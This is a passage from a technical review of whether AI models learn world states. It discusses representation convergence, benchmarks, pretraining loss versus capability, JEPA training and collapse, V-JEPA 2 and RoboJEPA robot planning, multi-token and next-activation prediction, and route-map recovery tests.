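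*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbors to the links that join the whole dataset, but weakens as the test becomes stricter about matching actual distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that the hypothesis is about the strictest kind of agreement, while the evidence for it is about one of the loosest. But they show that the correction itself can make the growth in geometric agreement disappear, so they consider global convergence an open question.

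Even full convergence would not show that models had recovered the state behind the data. Two perfect predictors of the simulated orbits could agree completely without representing the planets' masses. Karkada and colleagues' results on word statistics also explain how models could learn the same map of months or places just from training on similar text. Convergence would be good evidence that models pick up the same structure in their data, but how much of the world that structure includes depends on the data.

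### What the largest systems show

In 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used AI to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists its formalization in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, among the recent gains of language models. Such a proof takes very long chains of inference, whereas Detkov and Thomson's two-action transformers did no better than chance beyond four rounds. The failures of small networks therefore do not establish a limit on what AI systems can do.

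But the large systems differ from those networks in much more than the amount of data. They can write down an intermediate conclusion, read it back and build on it, and a proof checker can reject mistakes. A language model that never stored "Ines's child is Dana" can still work it out when someone asks, provided it recalls that Dana's parent is Ines. So a system may derive many consequences on request without having added them to the knowledge it uses when it answers immediately.

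Current models are also better at simple questions than their reputation suggests, but they are not perfectly reliable. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related questions.

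Occasional errors could cause a drop of that size without any deep confusion. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time, and sixteen in a row 61 percent. The test also overstates how often models fail in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. The kinds of errors are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of them, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. Most of the errors came from misreading the state in the picture, and reasoning can't easily correct a state that was wrong from the start. The test provides less evidence about dynamics, since only 16 of its questions concern common sense and physics.

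People used to do better than models on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 text questions that includes puzzles about space and time. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent, which the benchmark's website said was higher than every model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9 percent. That claim has since been crossed out on the website.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this progress comes largely from better prediction. He describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI's models have become better predictors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that their average penalty on a fixed set of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

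But how well a model predicts does not always reflect how capable it is. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this penalty, the pretraining loss, leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models.

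| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four but scores well below o1 and o3. GPT-4o and o1 predict equally well, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show a similar effect. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that reasoning models whose base versions predict equally well still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. He isn't sure that the same is true of the leading companies' systems.

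Prediction can also improve without more data. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and some of those advanced the frontier. Comparing one generation of models with the next therefore mixes the effects of data, size, algorithms and reinforcement learning.

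They are hard to separate because they interact. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements to algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. Detkov and Thomson measured the advantage of compositional training mostly in networks with fewer than a million parameters. That advantage could likewise grow at larger scales, or it could shrink if very large networks learn the hidden rules without compositional training.

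## Does it help to train models to predict states?

Training models to predict states has brought only modest gains in direct tests of whether they recover state. Sequence models that also predict several tokens ahead, or their own next activations, track a taxi through Manhattan somewhat better than ordinary ones but still don't recover the street map. Robots can plan arm movements with models that predict an abstract description of the next camera image, and these models improve steadily with size.

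### Predicting a description of what comes next

Compositional training changed which step a network had to predict. LeCun (2022), then at Meta and New York University, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that a model should predict an abstract representation of what comes next rather than every detail of it. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the argument with video. A model can often predict the path of a moving object, but not the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. If a ball covers 1 percent of the picture and waving grass covers the rest, errors in the grass will dominate the training penalty of a model that outputs pixels, and no amount of training can remove them.

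LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. For an agent that takes actions, training works as follows.

1. An encoder $E$ turns the current observation $o_k$ into a list of numbers, its embedding.
2. A predictor $P$ takes this embedding and the action $a_k$, and outputs a guess at the next embedding.
3. The agent acts, and the encoder turns the observation that follows, $o_{k+1}$, into an embedding too.
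4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the guess closer to the actual embedding.

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| P\big(E(o_k), g(a_k)\big) - E(o_{k+1}) \big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(E),$$

where $g$ puts the action into a form the predictor can read. The last term is there because the first has a trivial solution. Suppose the observations are photographs of the frog on its lily pads. If $E$ outputs the number of the frog's pad and $P$ adds one for "right", the error is zero. But the error is also zero if $E$ outputs 0 for every photograph and $P$ always predicts 0. This is representation collapse, in which, as *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) explains, all representations become the same useless vector. A next-token predictor can't escape in this way, because the data fix its targets.

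The term $\mathcal{R}$ penalizes collapse. The version in the loss above, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings toward a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, so constant embeddings get a high penalty. Assran and colleagues instead took the targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's. Training adjusts the first copy to reduce the loss, but the second copy changes only through this average. This makes collapse less likely but still possible, because a constant encoder would have zero loss. Freezing an encoder that has already learned useful embeddings prevents collapse.

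Avoiding collapse doesn't ensure that the encoder keeps the right information. The loss rewards keeping whatever is easy to predict, although *Flow Policies* states that the encoder keeps only what affects the next state. Suppose the embedding has room for one number, the lily pads are slippery, and a clock is visible in every photograph. The time in the next photograph is certain, but the frog might slip and land somewhere unexpected. An encoder that recorded only the time would have a lower loss than one that recorded only the frog's position, and its embeddings would still be well spread out.

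When the outcome is uncertain, a single prediction can also match none of the possible states. If a jump from pad 2 reaches pad 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise fails, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is 2.7, where there is no pad. LeCun's design allows for an extra variable, and varying it yields a set of possible futures, according to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026). The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a probabilistic JEPA that so far has been supported only by theory and toy experiments. The models that control robots make a single prediction.

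### Planning with a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. First, the encoder, with up to a billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. This stage involved no actions. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. Each action was the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

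The encoder's abstract description of each frame is larger than the frame itself. It uses 360,448 numbers to describe 256 by 256 pixels, which have 196,608 color values in total.

To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal as $z_g$ and looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\, \big\| P(a;\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \big\|_1 ,$$

where $z_k$ is the embedding of the current image and $s_k$ the gripper's current position. It samples 800 candidates, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats this ten times. The arm then carries out one action, and the system plans again from a new image. The researchers tested it in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations.

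| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but people did the long-range planning. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages and the final one, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps.

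The arm can also succeed without a very accurate model of the dynamics, because it can correct itself after every action. In one test, the correct movement was about 10 cm and the one selected using the model was about 5 cm, but the arm would still reach the target in a few steps.

The researchers also adapted Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, to the same robot data. With Cosmos, the robot reached the target point in 80 percent of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds with 800, so Cosmos was about 150 times slower per candidate. Its failures may come partly from having fewer candidates to choose from. The speed difference is still a strong practical argument for LeCun's approach, because planning requires predicting thousands of possible futures, and most of their pixels are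 irrelevant to choosing an action.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) scaled up the second stage. It trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot data with recorded actions, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2 used. The robot's only instruction was a photograph of the desired final state. The largest model succeeded in 67 percent of grasping trials, 50 percent of lifting trials and 27 percent of pick-and-place trials. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 60, 30 and 21 percent. By comparison, $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns written instructions directly into actions, succeeded in 53 percent of pick-and-place trials but only 5 percent of grasping trials and no lifting trials.

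In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a consistent order as training compute grew. Models could move the arm after about $10^{20}$ operations and move while holding an object after about $3 \times 10^{20}$. They began to get around obstacles at about $10^{21}$. None could push an object toward a target until about $10^{22}$.

Performance on the obstacle task also depended on how far ahead the models had to predict in training. When they were trained to predict two steps from their own earlier predictions, smaller models often beat larger ones. When the last phase of training used ten steps, performance rose clearly with compute. This fits the idea that hiding intermediate states forces a model to learn dynamics, but the ten-step training also used sharper images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

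### Predicting several tokens at once

Sequence models can learn to predict further ahead from their usual data. In multi-token prediction, a network predicts the next token and, from the same activations, the tokens after it. On the five-position line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next reports with the same probabilities. But the report two steps ahead is "left" with probability 0.22 from position 2, 0.33 from 3 and 0.39 from 4. A network that has to predict the next two reports at once must therefore distinguish all five positions immediately, whereas an ordinary transformer can work out the position later from the history.

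Zhong and colleagues showed in a simplified mathematical setting that this training pulls together the representations of histories that lead to the same future. But the training can teach a network moves that don't exist. They showed this with a tiny linear model and two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Under two-token training, the model also strengthened the connection from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so the training signal for predicting E from A reinforced A's connections to both.

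Their fix compares each long-range prediction with what the network computes once it has read the true tokens in between. Let $h_n$ be the network's final activations after token $n$, and let $\hat h_{n,k}$ be the activations from which it predicts the token $k$ steps ahead. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}} + 0.1 \sum_{k\ge2} \big\|\hat h_{n,k} - h_{n+k-1}\big\|^2 + 0.1 \sum_{k\ge2} \big\|\hat h_{n,k} - \mathrm{emb}(u_{n+k})\big\|^2 .$$

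The middle term compares the prediction with the real route, much as a JEPA compares its predicted embedding with the actual one. The last term compares the prediction with the embedding of the correct token $u_{n+k}$.

Zhong and colleagues measured the problem on artificial street networks with 100 intersections. They used pairs of moves that share a later step, with only one legal move in each pair.

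| Training | Probability of the illegal shortcut | Total probability of legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.000022 | 0.998 |
| Four tokens | 0.000133 | 0.989 |
| Four tokens with the fix | 0.000082 | 0.994 |

The fix reverses only about half of the increase in illegal moves caused by four-token training. If these rates held at every step and the network sampled its moves at random, a ten-move route would contain an illegal move about 2 percent of the time with ordinary training, 10 percent with four-token training and 6 percent with the fix.

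### Predicting the network's own next state

Teoh and colleagues moved further toward a JEPA. They trained a transformer together with a small second network that predicts the transformer's next activations $h_{t+1}$ from its current activations $h_t$ and the next token. The token plays the role of the action. Collapse is less of a risk than in a pure JEPA because the transformer must also predict the next token from $h_t$.

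They proved that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, $h_t$ is a belief state, meaning that it contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future. This is because the activations $h_t$ give the probabilities of the next token, and for each possible token, the small network gives $h_{t+1}$, which gives the probabilities of the token after that. Repeating these steps to the end of the sequence gives the probability of every possible continuation without using the history again.

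The theorem doesn't require $h_t$ to discard any of the history. Activations that stored all of it word for word would satisfy both conditions, since the small network would only have to add the latest token. In practice, the activations have a fixed size and the small network is simple, which should favor shorter summaries.

The method helped most on problems that require planning. In Countdown, where a model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33 percent with ordinary training to 59 percent with the method. Predicting eight extra tokens did almost as well, at 57 percent. The method barely helped on ordinary text. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 59.2 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.8 percent for ordinary training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token.

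### Separating storage from prediction

Another possibility is that the objective is fine but the architecture gives the same activations two jobs. At each position, a transformer's activations have to produce the next token, and later positions also read them to find out what has happened so far. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, propose that these jobs compete. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position $i$, the training signal there is proportional to

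$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{predict the next token}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{store what later predictions need}} .$$

Small transformers had already hinted at such a conflict, since Shai's team could not always recover belief states from the final layer alone.

Monea and colleagues inserted a marker after every token of the text. The network reads each token at its own position and predicts the next token at the marker that follows. Later positions can attend to all the text tokens but only to the 64 most recent markers, so the network has to store long-term information at the text tokens. To test whether any gain came from separating storage from prediction, they also trained a version with the same extra step in which the markers did both jobs, and another that kept all the markers in memory. These are the results for the largest models,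 which have 1.7 billion parameters.

| Version | Loss on new text | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.458 | 63.2% |
| Extra step, one position does both jobs | 2.410 | 64.8% |
| Extra step, all positions kept | 2.411 | 64.3% |
| Separate positions for storage and prediction | 2.390 | 66.3% |

The standard model needed about 2.6 times as many tokens to match the separated model's loss. In Monea and colleagues' own controls, the extra step alone provides 0.048 of the total 0.068 improvement in loss. Separation accounts for less than a third of that improvement and about half of the gain in benchmark accuracy, although they conclude that it is the key. The method can also double the compute needed for each training step, but it adds little to the compute needed to run the model.

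"State" in this study means any information that helps predict later tokens. The researchers tested the design on web text, where nobody can list the true states, so its lower loss doesn't show that it would recover a street map or a game board.

Some errors of state can be reduced without changing the training. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict the next frame of a game token by token and often duplicate or lose objects. It added a step that fills each place in the new frame with either a token from the previous frame or a newly generated one. An agent that practiced in the resulting simulations earned 72.5 percent of the possible reward in the survival game Craftax-classic, compared with 68.6 percent for the same model and settings without the step. The step works because it builds in something people already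 know, that objects usually persist.

### Is the token history already a state?

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, rejects the choice between language models and world models. He defines a world model by its states, its actions and a transition function, then shows that a language model fits. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. In symbols, with $V$ the vocabulary and $V^*$ the set of all finite sequences of tokens,

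$$S = V^*, \qquad A = V, \qquad T(s, a) = s \cdot a .$$

He then describes a continuous range of training objectives, from next-token prediction through multi-token prediction, summaries of the future and next-activation prediction to JEPA. On this view, language models are already on that range, and LeCun's approach is at its far end.

The formal claim is correct but not very informative. A full history counts as a state because nothing else about the past could improve a prediction. But this definition doesn't identify which histories are equivalent. On the line, "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both end at position 3, yet they are different states in Dubois's sense. A world model that treats every history as its own state is consistent with all of the roughly 34 billion ways to label the histories of four reports, while the one that tracks position is consistent with 32. The definition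 also fits an untrained network, since adding a token to a text requires no learning.

Dubois's better argument is that tokens are only the interface and the real world model is in the activations, as the Othello board is. This is an empirical claim about particular networks, which the formal definition neither supports nor refutes.

The range of objectives is more useful, because it shows how much each step reduces the available training data. Every objective up to next-activation prediction can use ordinary text, of which Dubois estimates there are about $10^{13}$ tokens. He expects a sharp drop at JEPA, to about $10^9$ samples, because it needs records of which action led to which observation. V-JEPA 2 suggests that the drop is less severe, since its encoder learned from video without actions and only its predictor needed robot data. There is still a shortage, however. Zholus and colleagues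 found that their models were already close to the lowest error that their 6,692 hours of data would allow, and they expect further progress to require more varied data.

Learning a compact state also risks discarding something that matters later, which the encoder can't then recover from its embeddings. A language model that keeps the whole text can go back to a detail that seemed irrelevant when it first appeared. Zhu points out that history can remain useful even to an agent that sees the full physical state, because past transitions help it work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment.

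### Results on the tests of state recovery

Zhong's and Teoh's teams both used the Manhattan taxi data, but their results aren't directly comparable because their training sets differed and the detours replaced 1 percent of turns in one case and 75 percent in the other.

| Routes used in training | Objective | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Next token | 0.11 | 0.69 |
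| Shortest routes | Eight tokens, with the fix | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Random walks | Next token | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Random walks | Eight tokens ahead | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Random walks | Next activations | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| – | True street map | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of these models passes. On the shortest routes, the new objective made the network better at treating equivalent histories alike but worse at telling different ones apart, with distinction precision falling from 0.36 to 0.29.

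On the random walks, the improvement with detours is substantial, but multi-token prediction produces it too, so it isn't evidence for predicting activations in particular. The rise in compression from 0.65 to 0.71 is small, and Beckmann's team found that this score mostly reflects how hard the rest of the ride is. The map drawn from the next-activation model's routes does look much better than the others, with few false streets, most of them short.

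Researchers have tested the robot models differently. Assran and colleagues showed that a small network can read actions from V-JEPA 2's embeddings, identifying 77 percent of the movements in a standard set of clips. As with Othello, this shows that the embeddings contain the information, but not that the model would use it to extrapolate. RoboJEPA's prediction error is the distance between its predictions and the encoder's own embeddings, so it can't show what the encoder left out. The simulated kitchens would allow a stricter test, because the position of every object is known. Researchers could label a few scenes by object positions, train a readout on RoboJEPA's predictions, and check whether it gives the same label to other scenes in the same state.
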